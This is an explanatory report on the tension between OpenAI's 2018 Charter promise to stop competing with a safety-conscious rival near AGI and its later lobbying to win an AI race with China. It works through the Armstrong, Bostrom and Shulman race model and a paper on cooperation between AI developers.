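# OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing and its later calls to win an AI race with China

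## What is the OpenAI Charter, and how does a race with China come into it?

OpenAI, the AI company that makes ChatGPT, published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit research laboratory. The Charter is a statement of principles, just over 400 words long, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most valuable work better than people can. In the Charter, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race among developers, and it promised to drop out under certain conditions. In March 2025, OpenAI wrote to the White House about a different race, between the United States and China, and urged the government to make sure the United States won.

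### A nonprofit laboratory

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at the new laboratory. Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher, became its research director. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk were co-chairs.

OpenAI (2015) explained in its founding announcement that AI had surprised people before, so nobody could predict when machines would match people at nearly every intellectual task. Such machines might benefit society enormously or damage it just as much. Before such machines arrived, the founders wanted there to be a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They thought this would be easier for a nonprofit, which owed nobody a financial return. Donors, including Altman, Musk,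 the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. They would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

OpenAI soon dropped some of that openness from its stated mission. American nonprofits have to describe their mission in their yearly tax return, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording from 2016 to 2024. The 2016 return included a sentence about building AI as part of a larger community and openly sharing plans. OpenAI deleted that sentence from its return for 2018, the year of the Charter. By 2024 only one line remained, that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. That last revision removed the word "safely", which OpenAI had added only in 2022, although the earlier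 versions did mention "safe AI technology". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) emphasizes the removal but wrongly states that every earlier return had contained the word.

### The Charter and its readers

OpenAI released the Charter on 9 April 2018, two months after Musk left its board. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) presented the news as a plan to make machines smarter than people.

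The Charter was primarily a guide for OpenAI itself. In its opening lines, OpenAI said it had refined the strategy over two years, with comments from people inside and outside the organisation, and would use it to guide its conduct throughout AGI's development. But OpenAI also wanted outsiders to read it. Nine days after the release, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, presented the full text to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told the members that the Charter governed how OpenAI approached its mission and the broader community, and that it should become easier and more acceptable for private companies to commit publicly to such standards.

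In the same testimony, Clark argued that if the United States led the development of AI, it could coordinate the world's response to the technology. Clark did not mention China and proposed mild measures: more funded doctoral places (including for students from abroad), government competitions, and better measurement of AI progress. Still, OpenAI was making this case for American leadership to Congress in the same month it published the Charter.

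The Charter begins with OpenAI's mission, which OpenAI said it would also consider fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve it. Four headings follow. Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the good of all and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and said its primary duty was to humanity. Under "long-term safety", it promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe, spread that research among other developers, and help a suitable rival that came close to AGI first. Under "technical leadership", it argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI affects society. Under "cooperative orientation", it promised to work with other institutions on AGI's global challenges and to keep sharing research on safety, policy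 and standards, though it expected to publish less of its other work.

### AGI, superintelligence and race dynamics

OpenAI defined AGI in the Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system does not have to be conscious or think as people do. OpenAI did not include a test or say who would decide, so informed people can disagree about whether a system qualifies. That question came up in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that the company's leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, openly invoked the arrival of AGI.

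Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. It means AI far more capable than the best human experts in almost every intellectual field. A system that did most office and laboratory jobs somewhat better than trained staff might count as AGI, but it would not be a superintelligence. OpenAI did not use the word in the Charter, but by 2026 it was using it regularly. In *Our principles*, for example, Altman (2026) described a future in which a few companies hold power because they control superintelligence, and said that OpenAI would resist that outcome.

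Race dynamics are the pressure on rival developers to cut safety work for fear that another will finish first. Suppose two laboratories are each close to a powerful new system and would like to spend six more months testing it. While one tests, the other may release its system and take the customers, investment and influence. Neither can be sure that the other will wait, so both shorten their tests, even if both care about safety and would prefer that both tested for longer. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of OpenAI's main rivals, have described being in a similar position. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports that both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer and that they could not slow down unilaterally.

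The same reasoning applies to governments. An American official who would otherwise accept a pause may reject it because they expect Chinese developers to carry on. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument in September 2026, in remarks that Curi and colleagues quoted: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### Three corporate forms

OpenAI was purely a nonprofit for a little over three years. By March 2019 its leaders had concluded that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that they would need to invest billions of dollars, far more than they had planned for in 2015. Donations would not cover this. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that cap would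 go to the nonprofit. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their investment. OpenAI also made the aims of the Charter the company's primary fiduciary obligation, and had investors and employees sign agreements that this obligation came first, even at the expense of their own financial stake.

The new company had around 100 employees and said it was working on new AI technologies rather than commercial products. That changed, most visibly when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By late 2024, OpenAI was raising $6.6 billion in a single round. Gioino reported that the money would turn into debt unless the company adopted a more conventional for-profit structure.

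It did so on 28 October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced that the business had become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose. Shareholders now own ordinary stock with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of the shares, but according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it has special rights that let it alone appoint the PBC's directors and replace them at any time.

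### The two positions, and a turn in 2026

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

In March 2025, Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told the White House that its forthcoming AI plan "should ensure that American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). Lehane wrote that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. OpenAI proposed to defend it through new infrastructure, wider use of AI in government, and federal policy on regulation, exports and copyright.

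OpenAI took both positions more than once. In 2019 it repeated the first to investors, saying it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if they then received nothing. In 2024 it had already argued for staying ahead of China, and OpenAI (2025) presented the March proposals as building on an "Economic Blueprint" from January 2025.

In 2026 OpenAI also began to call for limits on AI development that all the leading developers would share. In May it backed a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In June Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should make it possible to slow the most advanced development when safety work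 needed time to catch up. Pachocki went further in September in *An Alien Mind* (2026), where he called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd and said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed.

OpenAI still talked about American leadership. Three days after Pachocki's essay, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. In the same statement, Lehane called strong safeguards part of the infrastructure for lasting American leadership.

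The latest of these calls came on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman, now OpenAI's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI laboratories to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quoted a statement by Altman that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and people's own capabilities grew.

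| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2015 | Brockman and Sutskever announce OpenAI as a nonprofit with $1 billion in commitments |
| 9 April 2018 | OpenAI publishes the Charter |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI creates a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2024 | OpenAI publicly urges the United States to stay ahead of China in AI |
| 13 March 2025 | OpenAI sends the White House its proposals for keeping the American lead |
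| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI's business becomes a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation |
| 26 April 2026 | Altman publishes five new principles for OpenAI |
| 8 June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki call for an international body able to slow frontier development |
| 6 September 2026 | Pachocki argues against racing at all costs |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI proposes shared limits on superintelligence |

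## What exactly did OpenAI promise, and why might it make AGI safer?

OpenAI made its stop-and-assist commitment in three sentences of its Charter. It first said it was worried about a race late in AGI development. It then promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. In the third sentence, OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what would trigger the commitment.

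### What the words leave open

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned". Researchers often call an AI system aligned if it does what people intend, but here the word describes a project, so it most likely refers to the aims of the people running it. The obvious test is whether they share OpenAI's mission of AGI that benefits everyone. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from former OpenAI employees, law professors and others who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, uses "mission-aligned" instead. The test would still be hard to apply to a company that sincerely wants AGI to benefit everyone but also owes its shareholders a return, or to a government laboratory that wants the benefits for its own citizens first.

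A developer can be "safety-conscious" without being safe, because it can recognize a danger, spend heavily on it and still not know how to prevent it. OpenAI set no minimum, such as tests that the project must pass or a share of its computing power that it must devote to safety. The project does have to be value-aligned as well as safety-conscious, which would presumably rule out a careful developer working for a dictator. A well-meaning developer that skipped its safety tests wouldn't qualify either.

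The two-year example partly clarifies "comes close", but OpenAI introduced it with the words "typical" and "might be", so it could choose another threshold in a particular case. "Success" presumably means building AGI, but OpenAI gave no test for whether a system meets its definition of AGI. A forecast also depends on what the forecaster expects OpenAI to do, since a project might have a 45% chance of success on its own and a 60% chance with OpenAI's help.

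"Before we do" is ambiguous. It could mean that the rival must come close to building AGI while OpenAI is still some way off. Or it could mean that the rival must be close to beating OpenAI to AGI, however close OpenAI is. The two readings lead to the same result when one developer is well ahead, but they can differ when both are close.

OpenAI promised to "stop competing" only with the project in question. It would not obviously have to stop training large models or competing with anyone else. In 2018 it had no significant commercial products. Now ChatGPT competes with the chatbots of the companies most likely to qualify for help, and the Charter contains nothing about whether OpenAI would have to withdraw it. The Charter also has no rule for resuming competition if the project stalled or became careless.

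"Start assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computers. Not for Private Gain lists computing power, talent and intellectual property among the things OpenAI could offer another developer. OpenAI cannot carry out the whole promise alone, because the other developer would have to agree to accept its help. OpenAI wrote "we commit" and left only "specifics" to "case-by-case agreements", so the more natural reading is that it must stop competing first and then negotiate. One could also argue that it owes nothing until an agreement exists, which would let either side block the arrangement.

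OpenAI didn't say who would judge whether these conditions were met, so the decision falls to OpenAI by default. The organisation that would lose most by stopping would therefore decide whether a rival was good enough and close enough to AGI. Whether anyone could force OpenAI to stop is a separate question, though Not for Private Gain later listed the commitment, along with the rest of the Charter, as having survived the 2025 restructuring.

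### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival has a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 40% chance. Only the rival has passed OpenAI's example threshold, and it is also more likely to finish first. It is fairly clear that OpenAI should stop competing with the rival and offer to help.

The promise's weak point is the estimate of the rival's chance of success. If OpenAI's own forecasters put it at 48%, the example condition would not be met, and nobody could prove that the correct figure was 55%.

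Now suppose that each developer has a 60% chance of success within two years. Both numbers can be correct, since both developers might succeed in that time. If "before we do" refers to who got close first, and the rival passed 50% in January and OpenAI in March, then OpenAI should have stopped competing in January. If they passed 50% together, neither was first, and the Charter has no rule for that case. If the phrase refers to who will finish first, the rival has about an even chance of beating OpenAI, and it is unclear whether that counts as close. If the rival had adopted an identical charter, each would have as much reason as the other to stop competing. A merger would solve the problem, and in 2019 OpenAI told investors it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, but it had not written that into the Charter.

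With several projects competing, the race that worried OpenAI could also be well under way before any single project met the example condition. Suppose that three projects each have a 40% chance of success within two years and that these chances are independent. No project passes 50%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The true figure would be lower because real developers share methods and suppliers, so their chances rise and fall together.

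### Leading and giving way

Immediately after the commitment, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. Staying there requires competing, which puts pressure on other developers. The commitment also applies only if another developer gets close to AGI first, so OpenAI could keep its promise indefinitely by never falling behind. This gives it an incentive to keep up its pace, even though the promise was meant to prevent a race.

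The two passages fit together best if they apply at different times. OpenAI would lead while AGI was distant, but give way if someone suitable got near it first. Leading would also help OpenAI give way, because it would need expertise to judge how close a rival was, and staff and computers to offer. Not for Private Gain similarly describes OpenAI as trying to build AGI because the builder is best placed to make it safe, but putting its mission ahead of building AGI. On that account, the commitment covers a case in which racing would harm the mission.

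Someone could easily agree with this plan and still doubt that the handover would happen. A company that had spent years hiring and raising money to take the lead would have to reverse course within two years, based on a forecast.

### What OpenAI's leaders said it was for

In an April 2019 podcast interview quoted in Not for Private Gain, Brockman said, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." Brockman added that what mattered was AGI going well for the world. The letter also reports Altman's claim that nonprofit control was useful partly because it allowed OpenAI to stop competing with another organisation and help it.

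Altman explained the commitment again in February 2023, in the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* on OpenAI's website. Altman listed it with the cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit's control, as parts of a structure meant to give OpenAI the right incentives. The essay describes a clause "about assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them" late in AGI's development. This summary seems to cover more occasions than the Charter, because it leaves out the two-year example and the requirement that the other organisation be ahead. It also seems to offer a narrower kind of help, since OpenAI promised in the Charter to assist the project as a whole.

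In the same essay, Altman said he thought a slower transition from AGI to far more capable systems would be easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. The most advanced developers might also agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. The principles he published in April 2026 do not include the promise to give way, but he still expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

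### A model of the race

The theoretical case for giving way is older than the Charter. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It assumes that coming first is very valuable and that a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and a disaster otherwise. When μ is large, capability matters much more than risk-taking, but when μ is small, a team can overtake more capable rivals by taking fewer precautions.

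The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to another. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. When e is 0, a team does not care which team wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then calculated the Nash equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team can do better by changing only its own. Take two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Both choose the same s, and each wins half the time. Suppose that one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

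- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/2.

The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(2e). With n teams, the loss is ε/n, so s = μ/(en). Adding teams makes everyone less careful because each team wins less often and so is less often harmed by its own shortcuts.

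If each team knows only its own capability, x, the equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone's capabilities are public, the best team always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, the gap between its capability and that of the team in second place. It can afford a safety level of Δ/e. Any higher, and the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. With two teams, the formulas become:

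| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(2e) | 1 − μ/(2e) if μ < 2e; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own, x | x/(1 + e) | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) if μ < 1 + e; otherwise (1 + e)²/(3μ²) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(3e) if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/(3e) + (μ − e)³/(3eμ²) |

Setting μ at 1 gives the following chances of disaster. They show the direction of each effect but are not forecasts, since nobody knows μ or e for real developers.

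| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These races are safer with fewer teams and less enmity between them. More surprisingly, they are also safer when teams know less about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has a reason to take risks. This is awkward for the Charter, because OpenAI cannot tell that a rival has passed 50% without good information about its progress. If developers shared that information and then raced anyway, they might be worse off than if they had known nothing.

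### When one team withdraws

If one of two teams withdraws, the formulas no longer apply, because they assume a rival, but the result still follows from the set-up. The remaining team will win however slowly it works, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. It chooses total safety, and the chance of disaster falls to zero. This assumes that a patient team can make its AI completely safe, which no real developer yet knows how to do, so a real withdrawal would remove only the danger that comes from haste.

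The assumptions Armstrong and colleagues make imply that the losing team would want to withdraw if capabilities are public and e is below 1, though they did not calculate this. When capabilities are public, the second team loses anyway, so staying only makes the winner less careful. The winner's success is worth 1 − e to the second team, which is positive when e is below 1, so the second team does better by leaving and letting the winner take its time.

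The choice is harder for a team that might still win. Suppose two teams don't know their own or each other's capability, μ is 0.5 and enmity is 1. Both choose a safety level of 0.25, and staying in the race is worth 0.125 to each, while withdrawing is worth nothing. If enmity is 0.5 instead, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and withdrawing is worth 0.5, more than the 0.375 from staying. So a team that doesn't know whether it is behind will withdraw only if its enmity is low enough. OpenAI was in effect claiming to have low enmity when it wrote that it would count its mission as fulfilled if it helped others build safe AGI.

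The Charter gives the least guidance in the case of two developers at 60%, which is also where the danger is greatest in the model. If their capabilities are equal and public, Δ is zero, and the winner takes no precautions.

Assistance makes a difference when there is a third team. Suppose three teams have public capabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.1, so its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the second team withdraws, the lead grows to 0.3 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the second team's staff and computers then raise the leader's capability to 0.9, the lead grows to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

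However, removing a team can make the race slightly more dangerous when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from three teams to two raises the chance of disaster from about 3.1% to 4.7%. This happens because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Armstrong and colleagues still concluded that encouraging teams to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce their number, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

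### Cooperation between developers

The teams in this model cannot make agreements. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked how real companies might. They argued that responsible development can become a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them cooperated by keeping their investment in safety at an acceptable level, but each expects to gain by defecting.

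They compare the expected values of cooperating and defecting. Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates, and let a be the value of both cooperating, b of cooperating alone, c of defecting alone and d of both defecting. A company should cooperate if pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d.

Suppose a = 8, b = 0, c = 10 and d = 4. Defecting is then better whatever the other company does. If regulators fined companies for releasing unsafe systems, reducing c to 6, cooperating would be better once p passed two-thirds. If a careful company also lost less by falling behind, raising b to 2, p would only have to pass one-half. Askell and colleagues identified five factors that encourage cooperation, each corresponding to one of these variables: more trust (a higher p), a larger shared benefit (a higher a), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (a higher b), a smaller gain from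 defecting alone (a lower c) and a worse result if everyone defects (a lower d).

Their paper cites the Charter's commitment as an example of what companies might do when the leaders are close together, since a close race makes defecting more tempting. The commitment could make it less risky for a careful leader to spend six more months on tests, if that leader believes OpenAI will not overtake it. OpenAI's promise to help only safety-conscious projects also gives developers a reason to be safety-conscious.

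But Askell and colleagues mostly proposed milder measures. Companies can agree not to cut safety work to get ahead, while still competing in research and products. The paper recommends correcting false beliefs about rivals' interests, working together on shared research problems, opening more of AI development to oversight, and rewarding high safety standards. None of these requires a company to stop competing. The paper also warns that AI development may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. If so, helping one project reach AGI would not end the competition.

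### Objections to the promise

A promise to give up a race just before its most valuable moment is much easier to make years ahead than to keep. Not for Private Gain warned that even if OpenAI's new company announced that it would honour the commitment, it could easily abandon it without a reason connected to the mission. Altman partly addressed this problem in a 2018 interview that the letter quotes, saying that OpenAI had published the Charter so that the public would hold it accountable. Companies that deal with one another repeatedly also have a reason to protect their reputations. Askell and colleagues note that repeated dealings make cooperation easier, because companies can establish trust early and want to avoid retaliation.

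But reputation counts for less near the end of a race. If AGI gave one developer a large and lasting lead, its rivals might never get the chance to retaliate. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that companies play only once. They add that when an agreement is unclear, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. A rival deciding whether to take time for more tests would not be much reassured by "comes close" and "case-by-case agreements". A fixed threshold and an outside judge would make the promise much more believable. An example in their paper supports this. The American nuclear industry's self-regulation has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor nuclear companies and penalize them.

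Critics can also object that the promise encourages companies to cut corners, because it rewards whoever gets ahead and cutting corners is a good way to do that. The promise is meant to prevent this by applying only to safety-conscious projects. But OpenAI would then keep racing against a reckless leader, which would give that leader even less time for precautions. OpenAI would also have a motive to judge its rivals harshly, because it could keep competing with any rival it considered unsafe. Not for Private Gain urged the attorneys general to ask whether OpenAI thought other leading AI companies were not mission-aligned, and if so, why.

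OpenAI could use the case-by-case agreements to offer its help on condition that the leader ran certain tests or gave OpenAI's safety staff access to its systems. A borderline project would then have to become more careful to get the help. OpenAI left itself free to bargain this way but did not promise to.

The most serious difficulty, at least in the model, is that other developers may keep racing. How much a withdrawal helps depends on how capable the next team is. Suppose that the third team in the three-team example has a capability of 0.68 instead of 0.5. When the second team withdraws, the leader's lead grows only from 0.1 to 0.12, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 76%. If the second team also helps the leader, again raising its capability to 0.9, the chance falls to 56%. So helping matters more than stopping when several teams are close in capability, and one developer's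 promise is worth more if others make the same promise.

The remaining developer may also be one that the leader fears. In OpenAI's 2023 essay, Altman wrote that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm, as could a misaligned system. In the model, such fear counts as high enmity, which makes the leader less careful at any given gap. Whether a Chinese project could qualify for OpenAI's help is a separate dispute.

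Finally, if the two strongest developers joined forces, they could create a single project with enormous power. In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". Competition law might also restrict such a deal, and Askell and colleagues recommended joint research only where it complied with antitrust rules. OpenAI could try to write limits on the project's power into a case-by-case agreement. Without such limits, the only protection in the commitment itself is the requirement that the project be value-aligned.

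## What did OpenAI ask the United States to do in 2024 and 2025?

Between July 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI asked the American government for power plants, export rules, copyright protection, faster government purchasing and relief from state laws. Each time, it gave much the same reason, that China wanted to take the lead in AI. Its argument combined three claims that someone could easily accept or reject separately: that the United States should stay ahead of China, that it should move faster, and that developers should face lighter safety rules.

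### Two futures

On 25 July 2024, The Washington Post published an op-ed by Altman titled "Who will control the future of AI?" Altman described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and open up access to it. In the other, authoritarian governments or movements use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He called AI in the first future "democratic AI", a term OpenAI kept using for AI built and spread by the United States and its allies.

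Altman cited China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. The United States was ahead, but he thought authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up. He expected that if they took the lead, they would keep the scientific and medical benefits to themselves, force foreign companies to share user data, and develop new tools for spying and cyberattacks. He added that the world could get the most from AI while keeping its risks low only if the democratic side prevailed.

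Altman's two futures differ in who controls AI. He did not discuss a future in which a democratic country builds a system that nobody can control, although he had warned in 2023 that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm.

He asked American companies and the government to improve security at data centres so that hackers could not steal training data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. He also asked them to build many more data centres and power plants, and to train more engineers. He wanted the government to explain how it would apply export controls and foreign investment rules, including which chips, data and code companies could keep in other countries. Finally, he said the world needed new ways to set norms for AI, with a particular focus on safety.

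Altman wrote that the last request, setting norms, would require the United States to maintain a dialogue with China. One model he suggested for an international body was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. Another was a network of the AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were setting up, with a fund to help countries that followed democratic AI rules expand their computing power. He also mentioned ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names. He did not choose between them or propose a timetable.

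The Center for AI Policy, a group that urged Congress to require safe AI, objected the same day in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*. The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but called the safety part of the plan "vaporware", a word for products that companies announce and never deliver. He said Altman wanted investments that would benefit his business and was not calling for any immediate regulation.

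That was a fair description of the four requests. Better security would make AI somewhat safer by keeping powerful models away from thieves, but it would not require developers to test anything. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* noted a general undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. But Altman did not ask for weaker rules. The day before the op-ed appeared, he complained to Axios (2024) that governments were not treating AI seriously enough. He wanted the states to do more to help build data centres and supply them with power and water. Six months later, OpenAI asked the federal government to override some state laws.

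### The Economic Blueprint

OpenAI made that request in its Economic Blueprint, released on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to the White House. The February edition, *AI in America* (2025), described AI as "a race America can and must win". OpenAI estimated that investors around the world had $175 billion waiting for AI projects. Its main claim about China was that if the United States did not attract this money, it would go to projects backed by China and increase the Communist Party's influence.

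OpenAI supported its view of regulation by comparing AI to early cars. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of each car with a flag and limited cars to 4 miles per hour, which OpenAI said had stunted the British industry. American governments built roads instead, and the United States became the centre of car manufacturing. OpenAI accepted that AI developers should follow safety rules, as drivers must. But the comparison is weakest for the most powerful systems, because legislators can tighten traffic rules after a crash, while OpenAI had worried in its Charter that developers would not have time for adequate precautions before they built AGI.

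The Blueprint proposed that developers of large language models could volunteer to work with the federal government on designing tests, testing their models and sharing information. In return, they would receive preemption, meaning that federal law would displace binding state laws on the same subject. OpenAI did not propose letting the government block a model that did badly in these tests.

OpenAI asked for an exemption from state safety rules for risks that national security agencies would handle, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It wanted states to keep experimenting with AI in areas like education and healthcare. *Star-Spangled AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that OpenAI wanted total preemption of state safety rules while conceding very little. "Total" is too strong because the exemption was limited to those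 risks, but they are among the main reasons for regulating the most capable models.

OpenAI did ask for other safety measures. It wanted a coalition led by the United States to work towards shared safety standards abroad. It also said that AI companies should build protections against child sexual abuse material into their development process, and that developers should label AI-generated images, video and sound with information about their origin.

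### The March 2025 submission

OpenAI made its fullest case in its 13 March 2025 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing an AI Action Plan. Lehane opened by quoting Trump's order that the United States should "sustain and enhance" its global dominance in AI. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". This went slightly further than Altman's op-ed, which had reported 2030 as China's announced goal. OpenAI did not estimate in either document how likely China was to succeed.

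#### DeepSeek as a gauge

The new evidence was R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. Lehane wrote that R1's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models" and that the model mattered as a gauge of the competition. He argued that it showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

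If R1, a Chinese model, could match several American ones, the American lead was probably not wide, as Lehane said. To show that it was also narrowing, he would have needed an earlier measurement for comparison, and he did not give one.

Altman sounded much less worried two months later. According to *Senate Hearing 119-143*, Senator Ted Cruz asked him on 8 May how big a deal DeepSeek was. "Not a huge deal," Altman replied. He praised its researchers and expected more good models from them, but said it would be bad only if DeepSeek's app looked likely to replace ChatGPT and other American apps as people's default. Lehane had also played down R1's abilities, but he had treated its release as a warning that the lead was slipping, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's answer.

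Lehane also presented DeepSeek as a security risk, comparing it with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and that Chinese law required the company to hand over user data. He called DeepSeek state-controlled without giving evidence. The danger to users' data comes mainly from DeepSeek's app. At the May hearing, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said Microsoft did not let its employees use the app because data could go back to China. But DeepSeek had also published the model itself, so Microsoft could examine it and remove what it considered harmful.

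#### State laws

Lehane listed four Chinese advantages. China could quickly direct energy, engineers and money towards AI. It could also use the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, to pressure other countries into adopting Chinese systems. The other two were that American states could enforce their AI laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, and that Chinese developers were unlikely to respect other countries' copyright rules. On this argument, almost any rule that binds only American companies helps China.

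OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had proposed by early March. It asked for a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, much like the one in the Blueprint. The Department of Commerce would run it, perhaps by remaking the US AI Safety Institute, the government's centre for testing advanced models. Companies that joined could test their models on secure government premises and receive classified information about threats. They would also get easier access to government contracts, protection from liability, and preemption of state rules on the security of the most advanced models. Lehane acknowledged that preemption would need an act of Congress.

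The figure of 781 bills overstates the problem OpenAI was trying to solve. It includes bills about AI in general, many of which had no chance of becoming law, while the proposed relief concerned only the most advanced models. The submission's only example of a rule for those models was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. California's governor had already vetoed it in September 2024.

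#### Exports

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced chips and model weights. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move many more countries into the top one:

- Tier I would contain countries that committed to democratic AI principles and posed a relatively low risk of letting chips reach China. The government would remove the limits on how much computing power they could buy, and would coordinate bans on Huawei chips.
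- Tier II would contain only countries with a history of letting restricted technology reach Tier III. They would face stricter security requirements but could earn promotion.
- Tier III would contain China and a small group of countries aligned with it. They would have no access to democratic AI.

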